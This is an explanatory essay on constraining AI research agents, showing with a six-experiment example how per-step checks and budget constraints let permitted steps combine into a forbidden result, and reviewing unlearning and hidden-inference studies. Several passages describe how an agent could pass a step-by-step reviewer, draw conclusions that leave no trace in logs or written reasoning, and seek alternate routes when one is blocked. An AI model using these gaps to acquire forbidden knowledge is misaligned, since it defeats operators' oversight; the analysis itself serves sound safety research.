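# Per-Step Research Constraints and Cumulative Knowledge: How Permitted Steps Add Up to Forbidden Results

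## The setting: a research agent, a forbidden result and four kinds of constraint

A research agent is an AI system that chooses experiments, searches and calculations to find things out. Its operators may want it to learn a great deal without ever acquiring one particular result or body of knowledge, called the forbidden target, or X. The obvious safeguard, checking each step in advance and refusing any that look bad, can fail because findings combine. Two results may together imply X even if each reveals nothing about X on its own, so an agent that collects both has X even though every step passed its check. The question is what kind of limit would prevent this, and how much harmless research it would also stop.

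AI systems already carry out research in many steps, with people helping. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* describes a month-long project, finished by 1 November 2026, in which an AI system proposed a research direction and planned 384 experiments for a robotic laboratory. Chemists traced the failures to two incompatible ingredients, and the next round, with a replacement, succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, performed 11,382 instrument operations to store data in DNA and read it back without error, while people refilled the reagents and maintained the machines.

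### Research as a Markov decision process

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent and its environment interact in a series of steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then returns a numerical reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Steps may differ in duration, and an action may be purely computational, so literature searches and calculations count as actions, as do bench experiments.

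For a research agent, the state is what it has found so far, together with the condition of the laboratory. An action is the next experiment, a transition gives the odds of each outcome, and the reward is the research value of what comes out. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for picking the next action. The record of one whole run is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$. Without any constraint, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over $T$ steps:

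$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a project with a fixed end doesn't need one.

Statisticians already treat research this way. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) sets up the choice of successive experiments as an MDP in which each action is the design of the next experiment. The state combines a "belief state", which is what the experimenter currently knows about the unknown quantities, with a "physical state", which covers everything else that matters. The reward in this field is often information. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) describes a neural network that picks each experiment from the record of earlier designs and results, to gain as much information as possible over the whole sequence. Scoring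 the whole sequence makes the policy account for the long-term effects of each choice. Step-by-step checking is already mismatched with an agent that plans this way, because it evaluates only one step at a time.

A state is Markov if, given that state and the current action, the probability of what happens next doesn't depend on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto's chapter treats this as a requirement on how the state is described, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The position of the pieces on a chessboard almost meets the requirement, but whether a player may still castle depends on earlier moves, so the state has to include that as well. According to *Optimal experimental design*, a belief state alone is not enough when the probability of an outcome depends on which experiments came before (one of them may have used up a sample, for instance), and the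 missing facts should then be added to the physical state. Another option, mentioned in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is to use the full history of experiments and results as the state.

Costs work like rewards with the sign reversed. A Markovian cost is a number $c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so whether it can prevent X depends on what the state contains. A Markovian cost can be high on exactly the step that completes X if the state lists every finding so far. If the state describes only the laboratory, the cost can't single out that step, because the same experiment in the same laboratory gets the same cost whatever the agent knows. Low and Kumar (2024) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* that designers' knowledge of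 what is unsafe is incomplete, so the state they write down will very likely lack some of what a Markovian safety cost would need.

### Six experiments and one conclusion

A small example is enough to compare the limits. The agent can run six experiments, A to F, once each. Each experiment takes one step, always succeeds, and produces one finding labeled with the same letter. The research values are 5 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C, 2 for D, 2 for E and 1 for F, for a total of 17. The rules permit each experiment on its own. X follows from any set of findings that contains both A and B or both C and D, and from no other set.

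A derivation set is a minimal set of findings from which X follows. Here the derivation sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. A, B, C and D are called pieces because each is harmless alone but can contribute to X. E and F are unrelated to X. The agent's knowledge set consists of the findings it holds at a given moment. It starts empty and grows by one finding per step. The agent counts as having X as soon as its knowledge set contains a derivation set, even if it hasn't drawn the conclusion. In logicians' terms, X is then in the deductive closure of the knowledge set, which is everything that follows from those findings. The per-step check's only input is the proposed experiment.

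Of the 64 possible knowledge sets, 28 contain a derivation set and 36 do not. X carries no reward, so the agent has no reason to seek it, but an unconstrained agent still gets X because it runs all six experiments to earn the full 17 points. If it runs them in alphabetical order, it has X after the second step. No order delays X past the fifth step, because a knowledge set without X can hold at most four findings, one from each pair plus E and F. The most valuable such set is {A, C, E, F}, worth 11 points. An agent that avoids X therefore gives up at least 6 of the 17 points, and a limit that leaves it with less than 11 blocks more research than it needs to in order to prevent X.

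In real projects, experiments fail, evidence comes in degrees, and the operators don't have a list of derivation sets. The example leaves out these complications so that when a limit fails here, the cause is the form of the limit and not poor information.

### Four ways to write the limit

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that maximize reward within safety limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write these limits. Four forms are enough for a research agent. They differ in which quantity they sum and in whether the limit applies to the average over runs or to every run.

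The most popular is the constrained MDP, which is an MDP plus a limit $d$ on the expected total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d$$

The total cost of a run, averaged over all the runs that the policy could produce, must be at most $d$. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this constraint to its convenience, since the cost sum has the same structure as the reward sum and an algorithm can combine the two with a suitable weight and otherwise work much as before. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) studies a version for agents that never stop, which limits the long-run average cost per step.

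Because this kind of limit applies to an average, it allows steps with a very high cost if the agent is unlikely to reach them, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out. Suppose that acquiring X has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. A policy that acquires X in one run out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.01, so it satisfies any $d$ of 0.01 or more. That would be fine for electricity bills, but it is a poor fit for knowledge, since the 99 clean runs do not undo the one in which the agent learned X.

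A per-step constraint, also called a state-wise constraint, drops the sum and limits every step separately:

$$c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \le w \quad \text{for every } t$$

No single step may cost more than $w$. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which must avoid collisions at all times, and a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. One violation ruins the task, even if the average cost is low. The paper's algorithm limits the expected cost of each step, while the survey by Wachi and colleagues also lists a stricter version in which every step stays within the limit with certainty. The stricter version is the natural model of a reviewer who approves or refuses experiments one by one.

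Zhao and colleagues note that any policy that respects a per-step limit also respects a suitably chosen limit on the expected total, though the reverse does not hold. Without discounting, $T$ steps at no more than $w$ each add up to at most $Tw$. This ceiling is $6w$ for the six experiments and $1000w$ for a project of a thousand steps, so the per-step limit restricts the total less as the project gets longer.

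An anytime constraint puts the sum back and gets rid of the averaging. Write $c_t$ for the cost of step $t$ and $B$ for the budget (the italic letter, no relation to experiment B):

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \;\text{ for every } k \le T\,\right] = 1$$

Under an anytime constraint, the running total is certain never to exceed the budget. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) illustrates this with a vehicle on a long trip. The fuel burned on each road is a cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. The constraint covers every moment and not just the end because, with negative costs, a route's total could be within budget at the destination even though the car would have run out of fuel on the way. The research agent, by contrast, never unlearns a finding, so none of its steps has a negative cost, and a total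 that is within budget at the end was within budget throughout.

Under an anytime constraint, the agent must track its total cost so far. Singh and colleagues distinguish a stationary policy, which picks its action from the current state alone, from a history-dependent policy, which may use everything that has happened. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies which ignore the cost so far can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because without a record of the remaining budget they must either play safe throughout or risk an overrun. The running total is the only extra memory the agent needs. Wachi and colleagues show the same thing by turning the budget into a per-step limit that changes as the agent acts. Each cost is subtracted from the budget as it arises, and the next cost must fit into what remains.

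A budget would solve some problems of this shape, but it cannot block both routes to X while permitting every harmless combination of the six experiments. Suppose each experiment uses a fixed amount of a budget $B$, with A using $c_A$ and so on. To block both routes, the budget must satisfy $c_A + c_B > B$ and $c_C + c_D > B$, so the four amounts total more than $2B$. But A with C is harmless, and so is B with D. To permit those pairs, the budget must also satisfy $c_A + c_C \le B$ and $c_B + c_D \le B$, so the same four amounts total at most $2B$. These requirements contradict each other, so any budget that assigns fixed amounts to experiments either allows a route to X or blocks a harmless pair.

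The loss of value depends on how much of the budget each piece uses. If A, B, C and D use 1 unit each, E and F use none, and the budget is 1, the agent can keep only one of the first four. Its best choice is A with E and F, worth 8 when 11 was possible. A budget of 2 would allow more, but it would also let the agent keep A and B together. Someone who knows the derivation sets can do better by keeping the budget at 1 and having B and D use 1 unit each and A and C only 0.1. The agent can then keep A, C, E and F for the full 11, though the budget still rules out B with C, which is a harmless pair.

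The trouble lies in the adding. What makes B dangerous is the presence of A, and a sum of fixed costs has no place for that. A trajectory constraint does, because it limits an arbitrary function $f$ of the whole history:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[f(\tau)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

A number computed from the complete record of a run must average at most $\varepsilon$ over runs. Liu and colleagues stress that this number need not be a sum of per-step values, which makes the form more expressive than a cumulative limit. For the six experiments, let $f(\tau)$ be 1 if the run includes both A and B, or both C and D, and 0 otherwise, and set $\varepsilon$ to 0. Since $f$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if the probability of a run that yields X is zero, so averaging does not weaken the constraint here. The constraint excludes the 28 knowledge sets that contain X and permits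 the other 36, and the agent can earn its 11.

Low and Kumar use a closely related form. They label each whole trajectory safe or unsafe and require the proportion of safe trajectories to reach a threshold. Under their definition, one unsafe segment makes the whole trajectory unsafe, whatever the agent does later, so the definition is well suited to knowledge.

The other limits are all special cases of the trajectory constraint. If $f$ is the total cost of the run, the result is the constrained MDP. The strict per-step limit sets $f$ to 1 when any step costs more than $w$ and to 0 otherwise, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The anytime constraint also uses $\varepsilon = 0$, but sets $f$ to 1 when the running total ever exceeds the budget. Because the trajectory constraint can express all the others, it is at least as hard to compute with. Someone also has to supply $f$. In the example this takes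 one line because the two derivation sets are given, but an operator who does not know which findings combine into X cannot write it.

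## How a sequence of permitted steps passes a per-step check

A per-step check fails against combinations even when the reviewer makes no mistakes, and better algorithms for enforcing it do not help.

### The state-wise constrained MDP

An MDP with a per-step limit is called a state-wise constrained MDP. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the strict version, in which every transition the policy can produce must have a cost of at most $w$. It also describes a common two-layer design, which has the same structure as a research agent with a reviewer. The upper layer proposes the action with the highest expected reward, and the lower layer checks it and replaces it with a safe action if necessary.

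As the survey points out, whether a self-driving car is colliding with something depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. More recent work keeps this assumption. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls state-wise constraints "a prominent paradigm" and writes the safety requirement as a function of the current state alone. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) also uses such a function and requires it to stay at or below zero at every step. This is a sensible way to write the problem for cars and robots.

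### Carrying the largest cost in the state

The limit is harder to enforce than to state, because every transition adds a constraint. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), say that computation grows with nearly the cube of the number of steps, even with the fastest known algorithms. SCPO replaces all these constraints with a single one on the largest cost in a run. If that cost is within the limit, every other cost is too.

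A maximum is awkward for reinforcement learning, whose standard tools work on sums. SCPO gets around this by adding a running record $M_t$ to the state, which holds the largest cost so far. For costs that are never negative, $M_1 = 0$, and each step adds only the amount by which its cost exceeds the record:

$$\Delta_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \Delta_t$$

Suppose four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. The increments are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.2, and they add up to 0.7, the largest cost. SCPO can therefore limit the maximum by limiting a sum:

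$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\right] \le w$$

Training then proceeds in small updates. The algorithm runs the current policy, records the costs and increments, and uses them to estimate how a slightly different policy would change the reward and the expected largest cost. It picks the change that most improves the reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one, within a "trust region", and keeping the estimated largest cost plus a margin for error within $w$. If no change meets both conditions, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only reduces the cost.

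In tests on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones or hitting pillars, SCPO brought the rate of violations close to zero, and the competing methods did not. A humanoid robot had a higher total cost per episode under SCPO than under several rival methods because it took longer, more cautious routes, but its cost per step was the lowest. All these hazards can be detected in a single step, since a robot is either inside the zone or outside it.

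SCPO's guarantee covers only the average of the largest cost, so, like the constrained MDP, it can tolerate a rare bad run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, deal with this by limiting the mean of the largest cost plus $k$ times its variance. If the largest cost is 0 in 99 runs and 10 in the hundredth, the mean is 0.1, which satisfies a limit of 1, but the variance is 0.99, so with $k = 2$ the total is 2.08 and the policy fails. They prove that under their update the largest cost stays within $w$ with probability at least

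$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{k^2\psi + 1}$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest variance the largest cost can have. A larger $k$ pushes $p$ toward 1. "Absolute" is therefore a little generous, since the promise is high probability and not certainty. The implementation also treats some terms of the bound as tunable parameters and replaces some maxima with averages, so the proof does not fully cover the code that runs.

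### The six experiments under the check

SCPO has a memory, which might seem to be exactly what a per-step check lacks. But it remembers the wrong thing. Each of the six experiments is permitted on its own, so let each cost 0. In alphabetical order, the run looks like this:

| Step | Experiment | Cost | Largest cost so far | Points so far | Can the agent derive X? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 5 | No |
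| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | D | 0 | 0 | 14 | Yes |
| 5 | E | 0 | 0 | 16 | Yes |
| 6 | F | 0 | 0 | 17 | Yes |

The running maximum never increases, so SCPO has no violation to correct. The absolute version has none to correct either, because the largest cost is 0 in every run. The cost is therefore certain to stay within the limit, which is a stronger result than the theorem guarantees.

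Small positive costs would not change this. The larger of two costs is within the limit exactly when both are, so a check on the maximum passes A and B together whenever it passes each separately. A budget at least adds the two costs, so it can reject the pair when their sum exceeds the limit.

Checking future steps doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues use a feasibility function, which can be a discounted count of all future violations that is zero only if the policy stays safe from the current state onward. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) define a model that permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every later violation. Either method would stop a car before a collision with a wall became unavoidable. But both detect only future steps that individually exceed the limit, and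 the six experiments contain no such step.

Theile and colleagues also observe that once an agent can choose only among permitted actions, its constrained problem becomes an unconstrained MDP. They welcome this because unconstrained problems are generally easier to learn. Here all six experiments are permitted, so the agent still faces the original problem, whose best solution includes X.

The operators could instead use the per-step limit to ban some pieces outright. Banning B and D prevents X and still leaves A, C, E and F, which are worth 11 points, the most any agent can earn without X. But the ban applies whether or not the agent ever runs A. If A were unavailable, the agent could safely earn 10 points from B, C, E and F, but the ban would leave it with 6. Under the ban, the agent could reach only 16 of the 36 harmless knowledge sets.

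*FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) shows that a per-step limit can be rewritten as a limit on a total, by counting violations and requiring the count to stay at zero. A limit on a total cannot always be rewritten as a per-step limit. A video-game player may survive a certain number of attacks over a whole game, but nobody can divide that number among individual moments in advance. Likewise, the research agent is allowed either A or B but not both, and a fixed limit on each experiment cannot express that rule.

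### Same state, same cost

So far the costs have been fixed for each experiment. A more careful designer might let the cost of B vary with the state.

A Markovian cost $c(s, a, s')$ depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If two histories, $h$ and $h'$, end in the same state $s$, then taking the same action $a$ and reaching the same next state $s'$ has the same cost after either one. So if the state doesn't include what the agent knows, the cost doesn't depend on what the agent learned on the way to $s$.

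Suppose the cost function's only information about the state is a description of the laboratory, such as a clean bench and full reagent shelves. (The booking system may record which experiments the agent has run, but the cost function does not receive that record.) In one history the agent has run A, and in the other it has run E. In both, it has cleaned up and restocked, and it now proposes B. B completes X after A but is harmless after E, yet the check must return the same result in both cases. Approving B allows the agent to complete X in the first history, while refusing it blocks harmless research in the second.

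The agent might propose B from 24 of the knowledge sets that contain neither B nor X. In 12 of them it already holds A, so B would complete X, and in the other 12 B is harmless. A check that receives only the laboratory's condition and the proposal will be wrong in half of these situations, whichever answer it gives. Choosing a better $w$ or training the cost function on more data cannot fix this, because the check receives the same inputs in both cases.

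The methods for enforcing the constraint have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a separate penalty weight for each state, which is an improvement over one weight for all states. But the network's input is still the state, so an agent that has run A and an agent that has run E get the same weight. SCPO's running maximum doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0 in both histories.

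A Markovian cost can differ between the two histories if the state includes the knowledge set, because whether a cost is Markovian depends on how the state is described. SCPO enlarges the state for a similar reason. The rise in the largest cost depends on earlier steps, but it can be computed from the current step once $M_t$ is part of the state. A human reviewer who refuses B because they remember approving A last week is also using a larger state than the one on the form.

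### Why banning the last step fails

A per-step check cannot permit all the experiments and forbid only the last step, the one that produces X, because either A or B can be that step, depending on which the agent runs second. A rule against whichever comes second needs a record of what came first, which the per-step check lacks.

The last step could also mean the inference from A and B to X. A ban on it works only if the inference is an action. In an MDP, the agent receives a state and returns an action, and the trajectory doesn't record the computation in between. If the agent asks a laboratory computer to combine A and B, that request is an action and the check can refuse it. But the agent may also combine them while choosing its next experiment, and then the trajectory shows only the experiment. An agent that has worked out X can therefore produce the same trajectory as one that hasn't,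 and any cost computed from the trajectory will be the same for both.

How well such a ban works depends on how hard it is to infer X from A and B. The operators have a good chance of stopping an inference that requires weeks of calculation on monitored machines, but very little chance of stopping one that takes a few lines of reasoning. Recording the agent's written reasoning would catch the inferences it writes down, but nothing in the definition of a policy guarantees that the agent writes down all of them. Forbidding the agent to state X in its reports leaves A and B in its memory, and probably in the reports as well, where a reader could combine them.

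It is therefore better to intervene at the second piece than at the conclusion, because acquiring a piece takes an experiment, a search or a calculation that the operators can log, while drawing the conclusion may leave no trace. This is also the practical reason for counting the agent as having X once it holds a derivation set. The rule is strict because some agents will never make the inference, but the operators can't rely on finding out which ones do.

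### Reward for the pieces and reward for X

Optimization can lead an agent to acquire X in two ways, and a per-step check permits both. In the example as given, the agent is rewarded for the pieces and acquires X as a by-product. In the other case, the agent is rewarded for X and collects the pieces because they lead to it. The two cases differ in their reward function, so telling them apart doesn't require a theory of intention.

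With time for all six experiments, the two agents behave identically because each runs everything. They behave differently when they can't run every experiment. If the operators withdraw A and leave time for only two experiments, an agent rewarded only for the pieces runs B and C, the two most valuable that remain, and earns 7 points without getting X. An agent that also earns 10 points for X runs C and D instead, which are worth only 5 points by themselves but 15 with X. Any reward for X above 2 points causes this switch.

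Withdrawing A therefore keeps the first agent away from X, at least while time is short, but the second agent switches to the other derivation set. An agent rewarded for the pieces reaches X only where valuable findings happen to combine, so the operators can reduce the risk by offering it equally valuable work elsewhere. If the agent is instead rewarded for X, it searches for any permitted route, and the better it plans, the less the operators gain by closing one route while another stays open.

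Penalties also have to be larger when X itself earns points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may accept a penalty of 100 for a collision if it expects to gain more elsewhere. Suppose the operators can detect X, which the per-step check does not do, and subtract a penalty when the agent has it. With all six experiments available again, the agent rewarded only for the pieces can earn 17 points minus the penalty with X, or 11 without it, so any penalty above 6 deters it. If X earns another 10 points, the agent can earn 27 minus the penalty, and the penalty has to exceed 16.

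Operators can create the second case by accident. If they reward an application that works only for someone who knows X, every plan that earns the reward has to include a derivation set, even though X appears nowhere in the reward function.

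## How permitted findings combine into a forbidden one

Operators without a list of derivation sets need another way to tell when a set of findings amounts to X. Logic gives an exact answer for conclusions that follow by fixed rules. But scientists also draw conclusions that their findings only make likely, and some conclusions require another experiment.

### Deductive closure and derivation sets

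The definitions come from work on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained AI model lose a particular piece of knowledge. Deleting a fact achieves little if the model can still deduce it from other facts, as Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model holds two facts about an invented family: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross. One of their rules is

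$$(u, \text{husband}, w) \wedge (v, \text{father}, w) \rightarrow (u, \text{child}, v)$$

If $u$'s husband is $w$ and $v$'s father is also $w$, then $v$ is $u$'s child. A model with both facts and this rule can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child, even after an operator has deleted that statement.

Let $K$ be a set of facts and $R$ a set of rules. $K$ is deductively closed if applying the rules to it produces no new facts. The deductive closure of $K$, written $\Omega(K, R)$, is the smallest deductively closed set that contains $K$. We compute it by applying every rule to the known facts, adding the results, and repeating until a round adds nothing new.

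The same definition works for a research agent. If $K_t$ is its knowledge set after step $t$, the agent has X when

$$X \in \Omega(K_t, R)$$

In the same notation, a set of findings $D$ is a derivation set if

$$X \in \Omega(D, R), \qquad X \notin \Omega(D', R) \;\text{ for every smaller set } D' \subset D$$

Wu and colleagues do not use this term, but they define its counterpart, the minimal deep unlearning set. This is a set of facts whose removal prevents X from being derived from the remaining facts, with no fact removed needlessly. A removal works exactly when it takes at least one fact from every derivation set. For the six experiments, there are four minimal removals: {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The last gives up the least and amounts to the outright ban on B and D.

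Adding a finding never makes the closure smaller, so the order of the findings and the time between them don't matter. Checking findings two at a time can miss a forbidden conclusion. Suppose the model also learns that Nora Ross's brother is Wyatt, and that a second rule makes any sibling of Camila's child her child too. It then follows in two steps that Nora is Camila's child. Under these two rules, the conclusion needs all three facts, so a reviewer who compared each new fact with each earlier one would find no pair that yields it.

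Even a family tree offers many routes to the same fact. Wu and colleagues built a test set with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules, and for more than half of the facts their search found between 6 and 17 different minimal removals. (The unlearning methods they tried either left a route open or deleted many unrelated facts as well.)

The closure is also only as accurate and complete as the rules used to compute it. For example, the rule about husbands and fathers is wrong if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. Operators will block harmless research if a rule allows too many inferences, and they will overlook a route to X if a rule is missing. Someone who invents a family tree can write down all its rules, but no scientific field has a complete list.

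### Hints, explanations and missing experiments

Many scientific conclusions are inductive. They don't follow with certainty from any set of findings, but rest on a pattern across many observations, each of which is weak evidence alone. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Connecting the Dots* that it takes at least 122 flips to tell which with 90% confidence. One head multiplies the odds in favor of the 80% coin by only 8/7, and one tail multiplies them by 2/3. This case has no sharp derivation set, because flip 122 is no more decisive than flip 121, and almost any other 122 flips would have worked as well. Operators would have to choose the level of confidence at which the agent counts as having X.

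Abduction is inference to the best explanation. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) gives the example of a wet lawn, which suggests rain, though a sprinkler is the better guess if the day is dry and one is nearby. Unlike a deduction, an abduction can be overturned by a new finding even when its premises still hold, so an agent's confidence in X can fall as well as rise.

An agent that holds A and C is one experiment away from X, because it still needs B or D and cannot get either by reasoning. The operators can still refuse that experiment. Once the agent holds A and B, however, it needs only reasoning to reach X, so how far a model can reason from the evidence it already has matters a great deal.

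### What language models infer from scattered hints

A developer might try to keep a dangerous fact from a language model by deleting every statement of it from the training text. Treutlein and colleagues ran an early, direct test of whether a model could still infer such a fact from hints spread over many documents. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on documents that each contained a small hint, then asked them directly about the hidden fact. The models had none of the documents in their prompts and could not reason in writing.

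In the geography task, a document might give the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. No document said which city the number stood for, but together they implied that it was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbor would not give the answer away. The researchers set five such tasks:

| Task | Content of a training document | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
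| Locations | Distance or direction from a numbered city to a known one | Which city the number stands for | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | The outcome of a coin flip | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the answers told 70% coins from 80% coins for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models |
| Functions | An input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | GPT-3.5 defined most of the simple functions but struggled when they combined multiplication and addition |
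| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted, and Llama 3 reproduced the parity result.

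The experiment closest to combining findings had one of the weakest results. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one learned function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two functions. It was much better at inferring single hidden facts than at combining them.

GPT-3.5 did even worse when the researchers placed the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. But the prompt held at most 200 documents, compared with up to 32,000 relevant ones in training, and the model still could not write out its reasoning. A research agent is in a better position than these models were, because it can usually write out its reasoning and can keep its findings in context while it thinks.

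A more basic limitation of the experiment is that nobody had removed Paris from the original training data, so the model already knew the city and only had to attach a number to it. Inferring a result that no document has described is a different task. The fine-tuning data was also unusually clean, with thousands of documents about one narrow topic, while real hints are mixed in with unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable and thought it unlikely to appear in safety-relevant settings with the models of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

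Imran and colleagues tested a combination closer to a research agent's situation, with one half in the training data and the other in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then put examples in the prompt and asked the model for its name.

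After at least one German answer, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had already done so 49% of the time with no examples, so the German answers strengthened an existing preference. The test gave no support for Albatross or Axolotl, and GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's behavior. GPT-4o mini failed in every case.

A second experiment trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. The version already trained on the descriptions reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while the other took all seven. But the first version's tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked after two rounds and then declined, which is odd if it had inferred that it was imitating Axolotl. Imran and colleagues suggest it may have been forgetting its earlier training. They also leave open whether GPT-4o reasons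 in steps, from examples to behavior to name, or merely associates the three, which would not be enough to support long derivations.

One success in three is weak evidence, but the setup exposes a gap in the six-experiment example. The agent in that example starts with an empty knowledge set, while an agent that runs on a language model starts with everything it learned in training. Suppose the agent already knows A, but the operators' record of its findings starts empty. Of the 36 knowledge sets that look safe in the record, 12 contain B, and in all 12 the agent has X. The operators would miss this even with a perfect record of the agent's own experiments.

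### Removing a result and asking for it again

Operators could try to delete the starting knowledge that worries them. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still reason with deleted facts. They applied six unlearning methods to three models, then asked direct and multi-step questions. The multi-step questions covered six forms of reasoning: chaining facts, applying a general rule, swapping one name for another, combining conditions, ruling out alternatives, and working back from a false consequence.

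Their score, forget quality, is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. One unlearning method, applied to Llama-3.1-8B, scored 63.5% on chained facts but only 27.6% on questions that required working back from a false consequence. Another scored −54.8% on applying a general rule, which means the model answered more of those questions correctly after unlearning than before. Recovery methods restored part of the deleted knowledge, often more for multi-step questions than for direct ones.

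These numbers need careful interpretation because the deleted fact is needed to answer the question but is not itself the answer. One question, which doesn't mention France, is on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the model still has the link to France, though it might also have guessed "Europe" from the name. Either way, it has not rebuilt the deleted fact from other facts. The benchmark therefore tests whether the deleted fact is really gone, not whether a model could derive X without it. It also covers only factual questions in English, which language models helped to write and grade.

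In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes a test of whether a model can derive a result. The tester deletes a known result from the model, along with its "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that lead to it. After checking for leftovers, the tester gives the model a set of permitted axioms and tools and asks for the result again. A proof assistant (a program that verifies proofs) or a hidden set of software tests then checks the answer. Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem or the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to search for a string in a text. The paper reports no experiment.

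Unlike a deductive closure, the forget-closure runs backward, from the result to whatever leads to it. The forget-closure cannot include everything that entails the result, because the permitted axioms entail it too. If the tester removed enough to satisfy Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning, the result could not be deduced from what remained. The tester therefore has to delete the steps near the result and leave the distant premises, so the difficulty of the test depends on where the tester draws the line between them.

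Either outcome would also have a second explanation. A success might mean the deletion was incomplete, which is a serious possibility given what Qian and colleagues found. A failure might mean the deletion damaged the model's reasoning. In one of their comparisons, the method with the highest forget quality, 93%, halved the model's score on a reasoning test.

Never training on the result would be cleaner than deleting it afterwards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Such a model should contain no information about general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it derived the theory from earlier physics, the result would be easier to interpret because nothing had been deleted.

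Text from after the cutoff can still leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identifies the US president of 1936. They looked for such leaks by measuring the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while a modern model's probabilities changed little across the period.

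The evaluation of TypewriterLM covers its knowledge cutoff and general language ability, but doesn't test whether it can make a discovery that came after the cutoff. The model is probably too weak to make one anyway. It correctly answered 27.9% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing yields about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it is bad at physics, so the failure would not show that the theory couldn't be derived from its training data.

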